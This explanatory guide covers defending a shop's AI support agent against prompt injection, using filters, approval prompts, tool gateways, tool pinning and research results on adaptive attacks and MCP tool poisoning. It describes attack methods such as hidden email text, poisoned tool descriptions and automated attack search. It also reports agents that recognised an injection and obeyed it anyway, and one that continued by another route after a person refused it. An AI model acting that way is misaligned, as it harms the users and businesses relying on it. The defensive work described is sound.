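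*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the automatic checkers in three products on the same tasks. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's instructions nor any tool result. For instance, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying that other people's files were off limits.

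When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers missed only 8–26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers derived the sentence from the benchmark's answer key. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the checker brought no such improvement. The shop should tell its agent exactly which refunds it may make, instead of asking it to refund customers where appropriate.

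Clear instructions do not help when a command hides its effects. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each shell command in an isolated container with no network access, then gives a second model a short report of what changed. If the second model rejects the changes, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for secretly damaged files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. They ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so auto mode's result reflects its design more than the version Anthropic's customers use. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. Caper cannot rehearse a refund or an email, because their effects occur on other companies' computers.

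Users may not know that a model is making the decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that most offered either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. They set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created an email draft without asking. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

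### When the instruction comes through the user

Automatic approval works best when an attacker wants something the user did not ask for. The classifier receives only the employee's request to answer a customer and the agent's attempt to send out the customer list, not the malicious email. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Most of this resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, so the result does not show how well auto mode would withstand an adaptive attack.

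Both checks fail if the harmful instruction comes through the user, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. A classifier that checks for the user's consent finds it, and an approval prompt goes to the user, who already trusts the instruction.

Anthropic has since added hard denies to auto mode. These are categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them. The classifier still has to recognise that an action would leak secrets. For its riskiest actions, the shop could ask a second employee who has not seen the original message.

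### Which actions deserve a person's approval

People have limited attention for prompts, so the shop should save them for actions that could do serious harm, are irreversible and cannot be settled by a fixed rule. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Except in its fully autonomous mode, *PegasusAI Studio* prompts the user before every submission of a scientific workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

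Looking up an order and writing a draft need no prompt, because a lookup changes nothing and the employee can discard a bad draft. A refund to the original card for no more than the price of the order needs no prompt either, because code can check both conditions. A larger refund, perhaps because a leaking parcel ruined a carpet, needs a person's judgement. If one in 50 of the shop's 500 daily emails leads to such a case, the employee sees ten prompts a day. For actions that the shop can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

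Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so prompts need to be easy to judge as well as few. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions with the amount, recipient or data involved. Across all the groups, they refused about half of the prompts for actions that went beyond the task. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to wording alone, but clear wording takes the shop little effort.

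A refund prompt should show the amount, the card that will receive the money and the price of the order. It should also show whether the request came from the employee or from a customer's email. Salerno and colleagues recommend stating whether the user can reverse the action, and how. The program should take these facts from the tool call and the shop's records, not from the agent's explanation, which could mislead an employee as easily as it could a classifier.

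The prompt should also state what a refusal covers. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The employee needs one option to refuse this particular refund and another to forbid any refund for the order, and the program has to enforce the second choice on later calls.

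## Filtering text before it reaches the model

A pre-model filter can clean, label or block text before the agent reads it. Approval prompts and second-model checks come later, when the agent has already read the planted text and proposed an action. The shop would run a filter on incoming email and on whatever its tools return.

### One email and one tool result on their way in

Suppose the delivery complaint with the planted request for the customer list arrives again. The filter first parses it into sender, subject, body and attachments. Many emails carry the body twice, once as plain text and once as a formatted page, and the two versions may differ. If the employee's mail program displays one version and the agent reads the other, a stranger can send the agent text that the employee doesn't see. The filter should make sure both see the same text.

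Next, the filter removes anything a human reader would not see, such as comments in the page's code, text that matches the background colour and invisible characters. Ordinary code does this, so the result is predictable, but it only helps against hidden instructions. It does not remove a visible instruction, such as one at the end of a long complaint.

Small classifiers typically process about 500 tokens at a time, so the filter must split a long email into overlapping pieces and score each one. Otherwise, any text beyond the limit reaches the model unchecked. The shop can also cap the total length, since a complaint about a parcel rarely needs 5,000 words.

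The filter also attaches a source label, such as "outside sender, identity unverified". It should keep a copy of the label in its own records, because a sender can type a false label into the body of an email. Finally, a classifier scores the text from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles a prompt injection. The shop might pass text that scores below 0.5, redact the suspicious passage if the score is between 0.5 and 0.9, and block anything higher until the employee has looked at it.

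The courier's tracking page goes through the same steps, but the shop has a better option here because the agent needs only the parcel's status and expected delivery date. Ordinary code can copy those two fields, check that the first is a known status and the second is a date, and discard the rest of the page, including anything an attacker wrote there. This doesn't work for the email, because the agent has to answer its free text.

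Anthropic recommends that companies scan results from networked tools as rigorously as web pages, even if they have already vetted the tools, because a trustworthy connector can still deliver an untrustworthy document. It recommends scanning the results before the model reads them, despite the delay. If a poisoned result gets the agent to leak data, the log will contain only a successful, authorised call. The classifier that scans the results can be a smaller and faster model than the agent's own.

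The agent's memory needs filtering too. A planted instruction saved in the notes an agent keeps between sessions will return every time the agent starts, so Anthropic expects scans at the start of a session to become more common.

### What a classifier learns

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests four widely known filters: PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is proprietary, but the other three all start from BERT, a small language model that developers often use to sort text into categories. The developers train it on many harmless prompts and many known attacks until its scores separate the two groups. One version of PromptGuard has only 86 million parameters, so running it on every email takes little compute.

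A filter built this way recognises attacks that resemble its examples. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of ready-made attacks against an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With PromptGuard, two families never succeeded in 420 cases each, and a third succeeded once. The other two succeeded in 20% and 31% of cases, compared with 27% and 42% without the filter.

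Whoever installs the filter chooses the score at which it flags a message. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless messages.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary text, which limits how informative an alarm can be. Suppose a filter reads 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

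| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All items | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms (about 1%) are real. If attacks were ten times as common, the share would still be about 9%.

At the same rates, the shop's 500 emails a day would include one attack every 20 days, and the employee would see about 100 false alarms in that time. She would probably check them less and less carefully, as people do with approval prompts, and might release the real attack.

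False alarms also add up within a single task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless items has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm. An agent that researches a question on the web would trigger false alarms far more often than one that answers a single email.

The response to an alarm therefore has to cause little disruption. Instead of holding back every flagged email, the shop could let the agent draft a reply but switch off refunds and customer lookups while that email is in the agent's context. A false alarm then takes up a minute or two of the employee's time, and a real attack can't use the agent to issue refunds or look up customers.

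### Marking text instead of blocking it

Spotlighting, a technique from researchers at Microsoft, lets untrusted text into the context but marks it. The simplest version puts a marker before and after the text and tells the model to treat everything in between as data. Other versions insert a symbol between the words or encode the whole text, so that the model can recognise any part of it as untrusted. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last.

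Neither technique blocks anything, so there are no false alarms. But both work only if the model takes the marks into account, and an attacker can try to write text that makes it ignore them. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with instructions planted in the data. Ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When the researchers tuned their attacks to the defence, the success rate was at least 95% on three of the four models. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%.

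He and colleagues found that sandwiching helped more than spotlighting. On Qwen3-4B, sandwiching lowered the average success rate of adaptive attacks from 32% to 16%, while spotlighting and PromptGuard each lowered it only to 28%. With PIGuard, the rate was 34%. Repeating the employee's request takes one line of code, so the shop has little reason not to do it.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

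Developers often test a defence with attack texts that were already public when they built it. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences, including filters, marking techniques, specially trained models, and detectors that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. Some were designed against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. Many had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers, but the researchers' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

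For the filters, the researchers used an automated search for attacks. One language model proposes a planted text, and the researchers run the protected agent on it. A second model grades how close the attack came to succeeding, on a scale of 1 to 10. The first model then writes new versions based on earlier attempts and their grades, for up to 800 runs per scenario. The results below are for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column excludes scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

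| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard blocked the fixed attack in every scenario, but the adaptive search got past it in 71% of them. The filter also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the filter. With no filter, GPT-5 Mini completed 72% of ordinary tasks, and adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios after a median of 58 attempts. That is about as much resistance as Gemini 2.5 Pro had with PIGuard, without the drop in completed tasks.

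How much work is lost may depend on how the filter is set up. He and colleagues also used AgentDojo and found no loss from PIGuard when no attack was present. Their agent completed 64% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 62% without it. The two teams used different models and may have handled flagged text differently, so the shop would have to measure the loss on its own mail.

The attacks also got through when Nasr and colleagues combined several filters. Many successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile. A filter with a threshold low enough to catch them would also stop a great deal of ordinary correspondence.

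People were better at this than the automated search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and together defeated all 40 challenges. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the advantage came from having many people try.

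One of the detectors, MELON, doesn't judge wording, but an attacker can still adapt to it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the retrieved text probably caused them. The automated search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios on one model without a description of the method. When given a description, the search produced text that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

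He and colleagues repeated the comparison in June 2026 with seven defences, taking the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each. On Qwen3-4B, these attacks had an average success rate of 21.7% when fixed and 41.8% when adaptive. On a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for fixed ones.

The rise on Qwen3-4B somewhat overstates the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40. The researchers chose those 40 because the undefended agent had already failed on them or on close variants. Even without any defence, the highest attack success rate rose from 46% to 58%. The PIGuard results show the effect of adaptation more clearly. PIGuard reduced the average success of fixed attacks from 33% to 3%, but under adaptive attack the agent did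 no better with it than without it.

### What filters are still good for

Defenders of filters reply that few attackers work this hard. Someone who sends the same text to ten thousand companies does not tune it for each one, and a filter that recognises the text stops every copy. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They consider detectors limited but useful, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

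Filters also make attacks take more work, although the measured increase is modest. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, which is still few for an automated attacker.

The attackers in these tests had more feedback than a stranger emailing the shop, who would see only the reply, if one came. The automated search received the filter's score after every attempt, and contest participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nasr and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. An attacker can also download an open filter such as PromptGuard and practise on the copy.

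The shop should at least not send automatic messages telling senders that the filter has blocked their email, because these give attackers feedback. If one sender triggers several alarms in a short time, a person should look at all the messages together, since an attacker who needs dozens of attempts leaves a pattern that isn't visible in any single message.

### Judging the text or judging the action

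He and colleagues attribute the failures to what these defences try to determine. A filter estimates whether a text looks like an attack, but the shop needs to know whether the agent's next action serves the employee's request. A filter may flag a legitimate instruction in an email, such as the earlier request to send a replacement to an office. A filter trained to recognise commands may also give a low score to a harmful step that an attacker presents as a plain fact or a routine part of the job.

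The attacker can keep rewording the text while pursuing the same goal but cannot change what the employee asked for, so the defence can compare each action with that request. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate classifier for a similar comparison. RETA, a method from He and colleagues, instead trains the agent's own model to make the comparison. After each tool result, the model must identify anything in it meant to redirect the task, then explain why its next tool calls follow from the user's request alone.

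The training has two stages. In the first, an attacker model writes planted instructions against an undefended agent. It receives a reward when an instruction works, and a further reward when the approach differs from those it has already used. In the second, the agent's model trains on the successful attacks, with separate rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning properly about the difference between the two.

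The attacker model is rewarded for variety because, in an earlier trial without this reward, it kept reusing two successful templates and the agent learned to resist little else. The success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 26% before training to 31% afterwards.

RETA cut the average success rate of six kinds of adaptive attack from 32% to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and from 14% to 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the agents weren't under attack, the share of tasks they completed fell slightly, from 62% to 61% on Qwen3-4B and from 48% to 45% on Llama-3.1-8B.

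These results are promising, but the test set is small. The strongest attack against Qwen3-4B succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. The attacks were also weaker than those of Nasr et al. He et al. used a similar automated search but allowed 200 runs per case instead of 800. Their search succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B in only 58% of cases, while Nasr et al.'s beat undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. A stronger attacker might well get past RETA more often.

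In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly described the planted instruction as untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. In others, it refused to use information that the task required because the information came from an untrusted source. The second problem would be common in the shop. The employee asks the agent to answer a customer, but only the customer's email contains the address for the replacement, so an agent that may act only on the employee's words cannot send the parcel.

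RETA also requires access to the model's weights, so a shop that rents its model from a large developer cannot train it this way and has to rely on the resistance the developer has built in. The reasoning that RETA adds before each action also takes time.

### The model's own resistance

That resistance has improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Some rival models failed up to 92% of the time. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, the rate after 100 attempts was the 5–6% mentioned earlier. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports a rate near zero after 100 attempts for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too risky for general release in April 2026.

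Newer models have different figures because the tests have changed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives attack success rates after 15 attempts on another Gray Swan benchmark: 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. These numbers don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.7, since the two models faced different attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

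Results also vary with the agent's job. In browser tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

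Fixed attacks now reveal little about how vulnerable frontier models are. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated jailbreak. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different problems, but a developer who tests a support agent only with well-known injection texts would probably also be testing the attacks that are easiest to resist.

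Developers are hard to compare because they publish different measurements. When VentureBeat compared their disclosures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, only Anthropic had published how attack success rates changed over repeated attempts. OpenAI gave benchmark scores, and Google reported improvements over its earlier models without giving the underlying rates. A shop choosing a model should ask for the attack success rate after many adaptive attempts, on tasks similar to its own.

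Even a resistant model can accept a false statement as true. In Anthropic's general behaviour tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A customer might write that the manager has already approved a refund of £400. There is no good reason for a filter to block this message, because it contains no hidden text or command and honest customers send similar ones. The agent should look for the approval in the shop's own records, and the payment service should refuse the refund if no approval is recorded there.

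## Checking connected tools and every call to them

A filter on incoming email does not check the agent's tools, whose descriptions are already in the agent's context when the first email arrives. The shop also needs to check which tools its agent connects to, and then every call the agent makes to them.

### Poisoned descriptions

A poisoned tool description contains a hidden instruction to the model. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the model reads all the descriptions before it chooses a tool. A malicious parcel-tracking server could use a tool description to make the agent misuse the shop's own mail tool.

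In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often this works. They connected agents to one harmless server and one malicious one, placed a fake secret among the agent's files and gave the agent an ordinary task. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and one setup without a framework. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a result. Success usually meant that the agent made a call that served the attacker. In 12% of the successes, the researchers also confirmed that the secret had reached the attacker's server.

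The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% of the time against Amazon Nova Pro, whereas the rates for nine of the twelve setups fell between 23% and 26%. The scenarios were fixed and drew on published techniques, so the low rates are weak evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the instruction as a prompt injection and then followed it.

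None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions. Pydantic AI's lower rate (16.6%) was a side effect of its rule against registering two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. The shop can adopt this rule as a defence.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass descriptions on unchanged, while Microsoft and the company behind Haystack treat a connected server as trusted. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that, according to the MCP specification itself, the protocol cannot enforce tool safety. Whoever deploys the agent therefore has to check the tools.

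### Tools that change after approval

A server can also pass a review and turn harmful later, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026) lists several forms: the operator rewrites a description, adds harmful code, moves the service to another address, or picks up a compromised version of somebody else's software. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites postmark-mcp, an email connector that had 15 clean releases before its publisher added code to steal email.

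Harmless changes to MCP servers are so common that a malicious one does not stand out. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected every entry in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed while keeping the same identifiers. In most cases only the server's general description had changed, but 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote service to a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

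The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it has no record of changes to the text the model reads. Reviews also go out of date quickly. Of the servers that changed, at least half had their first change on the day they were published.

### Approving, pinning and testing tools

An approved registry is an organisation's own list of the servers its agents may use. The shop's list would contain only the order database, mail, payments and a tool for fetching web pages. Somebody has to review each entry, because a server's popularity is not a reliable guide to its security. Kraishan found signs of a serious weakness in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second least popular tenth, but no steady trend in between.

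For a local server, the shop can pin the exact version it reviewed, so that updates install only when somebody chooses to install them. Because pinning also holds back security fixes, somebody has to check new versions regularly. For a remote server, the shop can pin the address and the tool descriptions but not the code.

To pin a description, the agent's program or a gateway stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. The process has three steps:

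1. When the shop approves a server, the program computes a hash of each tool's name, description and argument schema.
2. Whenever the server sends its tool list, the program computes the hashes again and compares them.
3. If a hash differs or a new tool appears, the program withholds that tool from the model until a person has read the new text.

The program should hash each tool separately, because a server may send different lists to different callers. This method works even if the server does not announce changes, but it does not detect a description that was malicious from the start, or a change to a tool's code that leaves the description the same.

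Shaikh and Montaruli also tested a simple scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in new descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them only because they mentioned another tool by name. A company with hundreds of tools might accept that accuracy for a first screen. The shop has so few tools that an employee can read every description in full.

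Testing on fake data checks what the connector's code does. The shop runs the connector in an isolated environment with invented customers and watches its outgoing requests. If the connector sends an invented customer's address to a server that doesn't need it, the shop rejects the connector.

Such a test can miss code that activates later. A digital signature doesn't solve this, because it proves who published a program but not what it does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues built a signed tool for reading scanned documents that kept data from earlier calls and hid it in a later request to an approved destination. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and destinations a tool can reach, blocked a direct transfer to an unapproved server but missed this leak in every trial.

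Their remedy is to run every call in fresh copies of the tool and give each copy only the data its destination is allowed to have. Hidden code can still run, but it has no other data to send. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 runs of attacks they wrote themselves, while the alternatives they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The guarantee assumes that the copies cannot communicate with each other. The shop can get part of the benefit by restarting its connectors between customers and giving each connector one order at a time.

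None of these checks covers the data a tool returns. The shop can audit one version of the mail connector's code, but emails arrive after the audit and can come from anyone, so they still need filtering.

### How common weak servers are

Kraishan's census also gives the most careful recent estimate of ordinary security flaws in MCP servers. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the registry's 21,643 servers. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. Kraishan then checked by hand 294 of the scanner's findings and 120 files in which it had found nothing.

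Only 56% of the checked findings were real, and the share varied widely by type. For command injection, in which a caller can make the server run commands of their choice, just 7 of 42 findings were real. Kraishan therefore multiplied the scanner's rate for each weakness by the share of checked findings of that type that were real.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without adequate protection | 9.57% | 6.83% |
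| Relies on outside software without fixing its version | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Passes the caller's credentials on to another service | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | 0% | – |

The scanner flagged a high-severity weakness in 11.1% of servers, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. One person did all the labelling, and the correction does not account for flaws the scanner missed. The census also does not cover the third of the registry whose code was unavailable.

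Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned descriptions, which suggests that blatant cases are rare in the public registry. This is not strong evidence about subtle cases, since Shaikh and Montaruli's similar scanner missed more than half of their scenarios. Kraishan's scanner also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers instead of source code. Padilla confirmed 640 servers on the public internet in July 2026, actively tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the standard way for one service to grant another limited access. Some of those may have had another form of login or offered only public information. The sample probably leans towards open servers, because those are the easiest for a stranger to test.

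*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities among 119 records of publicly disclosed flaws. Most involved command injection, access to files outside the permitted folder, or remote execution of code. Command injection is rare in Kraishan's census but prominent in these records, probably because researchers look for severe flaws and report them. For the shop, the most useful checks are routine ones: whether the server requires a login, who can reach it and which versions of other software it uses.

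### One call through a tool gateway

Even a well-vetted payment connector will carry out a fraudulent refund if the agent requests one. A tool gateway can stop the refund because every call passes through it before reaching the tool. Suppose a lamp arrives broken, and the agent proposes to refund £35 on order 1042.

1. The gateway authenticates the caller, to confirm that the request comes from the support agent.
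2. It looks up the policy for this caller and the refund tool. If the policy doesn't mention a tool, the gateway denies the call.
3. It compares the arguments (the order number, amount and card) with the shop's own records.
4. It checks how many refunds the agent has already made today.
5. It allows, redacts, denies or escalates the call.
6. It logs the call and the decision.

The third step matters most here. A policy that checks only the tool's name would treat a £35 refund and a £5,000 refund alike. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example, for Amazon's own gateway, of a rule that also checks arguments. It allows only a user called John to issue refunds, up to $500. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule mistakenly accepts only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Whoever writes such a rule should test it at the limit as well as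 on either side.

A fixed limit would also let the agent refund £400 on a £20 order. The shop's rule therefore needs the price of the order. In plain pseudocode:

```
when the refund tool is called with (order_id, amount, card):

    order = look up order_id in the shop's records

    if the caller is not the support agent:             deny
    if the order does not exist:                        deny
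    if it is not the order this email is about:         deny
    if the card is not the one that paid for the order: deny
    if the amount is zero or less:                      deny

    if order.already_refunded + amount > order.price:   escalate
    if automatic_refunds_today >= 40:                   escalate

    otherwise:                                          allow
```

The rule adds up everything the shop has refunded on the order, so the agent cannot get round the limit by splitting a large refund into small ones. The gateway has to check the total and reserve the new amount in a single step. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together could each pass the check before either counts towards the total. Ordinary code should also identify which order the email is about, for instance by matching the sender to an open order, because a planted instruction can influence the agent's choice.

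Redaction suits outgoing email, though it makes no sense for a refund. If a reply contains a customer's full card number, the gateway can remove the number and send the rest. Escalation sends the call to the employee for approval.

Rate limits contain the damage when a rule has a gap. Kodathala's gateway counts only the calls it allows, so an attacker cannot use up the daily limit with requests the gateway rejects. A limit that resets at midnight permits 40 refunds just before midnight and 40 more just after, so the shop might prefer to count refunds over the previous 24 hours.

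Each log entry should record the caller, the tool, the arguments, the decision and the reason for it. In Kodathala's log, each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Somebody who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain from the beginning. To detect that, the shop has to store the latest hash somewhere else from time to time. The log will also contain customers' details, so it needs its own access limits.

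### Fixed rules on a separate host

Kodathala's aiAuthZ, a gateway published in July 2026, runs on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials, so a compromised agent cannot read or rewrite the rules. The gateway checks the caller's role, the arguments and the rate limit, in that order, and ties each call to the last message from a verified person. A decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the models in the tests took 1 to 12 seconds to respond.

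Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, running each five times. The fully tested models attempted the harmful call at least once in 0% to 62% of scenarios, depending on the model. With aiAuthZ, no harmful call reached a tool. This was certain in advance, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the caller in the test was someone else. The test confirms that the gateway works the same way with every model, but not that it can separate good calls from bad ones when the caller is allowed to use the tool.

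A test on the banking tasks in AgentDojo is more informative. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. Without a defence, neither of the two models fell for the attacks. With aiAuthZ, the models made seven calls that would have served the attacker, and the gateway blocked all seven. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. A drop of 20 percentage points from one payment implies that there were only about five ordinary tasks, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

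The same kind of rule would interfere with fewer legitimate requests at the shop. People often ask a banking assistant to pay somebody new, but a refund normally goes back to the card used for the order.

### Checking each action against the task

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, May 2026) starts from the task instead of a fixed list of permissions. It uses the user's request and the organisation's policy to determine what the agent may do, and to which files, people or services. A document or web page can give the agent information but cannot add to what it is allowed to do. If the employee asks for a reply to one customer, an email that mentions a second recipient doesn't authorise the agent to write to that person.

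AIRGuard first translates each tool call into a common form that records the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the source that prompted it. It then checks whether the task's authority covers the action. For sensitive actions it also estimates the risk, and this estimate can make the decision stricter but never more lenient. Besides allowing or blocking an action, AIRGuard can log it for review, ask the user, inspect a script before it runs, or confine the action to a sandbox or quarantine. It keeps a record of earlier steps to catch suspicious sequences, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

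The researchers tested AIRGuard on DTAP-150, a benchmark with 100 malicious and 50 ordinary tasks in areas such as finance, law and file management.

| Model | Attack success without AIRGuard | With AIRGuard | Ordinary tasks completed without AIRGuard | With AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% |
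| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% | 3% | 90% | 78% |

AIRGuard prevented most of the attacks, but the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 11 to 18 percentage points. Attacks succeeded about as often against two other runtime defences, MELON and ARGUS, but the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks than with AIRGuard. They completed 42% to 52% with MELON and 52% to 60% with ARGUS, which checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each action.

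On a second benchmark, AgentTrap, AIRGuard reduced the share of ordinary work completed by at most four percentage points. It cut attack success from 36.3% to 5.5% with Sonnet 4.6, but only from 13.2% to 8.8% with GPT-5.4-mini. Neither benchmark's attacks were tuned to AIRGuard. In most of the remaining failures with the two GPT models, AIRGuard did not classify the decisive action as risky.

Enforcement outside the model was essential. When Qin and colleagues put AIRGuard's policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it, attack success on DTAP-150 fell only from 22% to 17%. With enforcement, it fell to 4%. The prompt alone did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed, so it is a reasonable supplement to a gateway, though a poor replacement for one.

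### Fixed rules for clear cases, context for the rest

Fixed rules work well for refunds because the shop can state the conditions exactly. Replies to customers are harder to check with fixed rules because a message can go to the right person and still reveal more than it should, such as an employee's note calling the customer difficult.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, University of Chicago, August 2026) proposes two kinds of check. Each agent would have a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts all its requests, messages and calls to outside services. The sidecar would send clear cases to fixed rules and unclear ones to a second check that considers the user's intent, the task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions. Both checks would apply policies that administrators set in a central system that the agent can't reach.

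In the shop, the sidecar would apply the refund rule to refunds and the contextual check to replies, so the slower, less predictable check would not run on calls that fixed rules can decide. But the design depends heavily on sorting calls correctly. If the sidecar classifies a sensitive reply as a clear case, and the fixed rules check only the recipient, the contextual check will not run on the reply's text.

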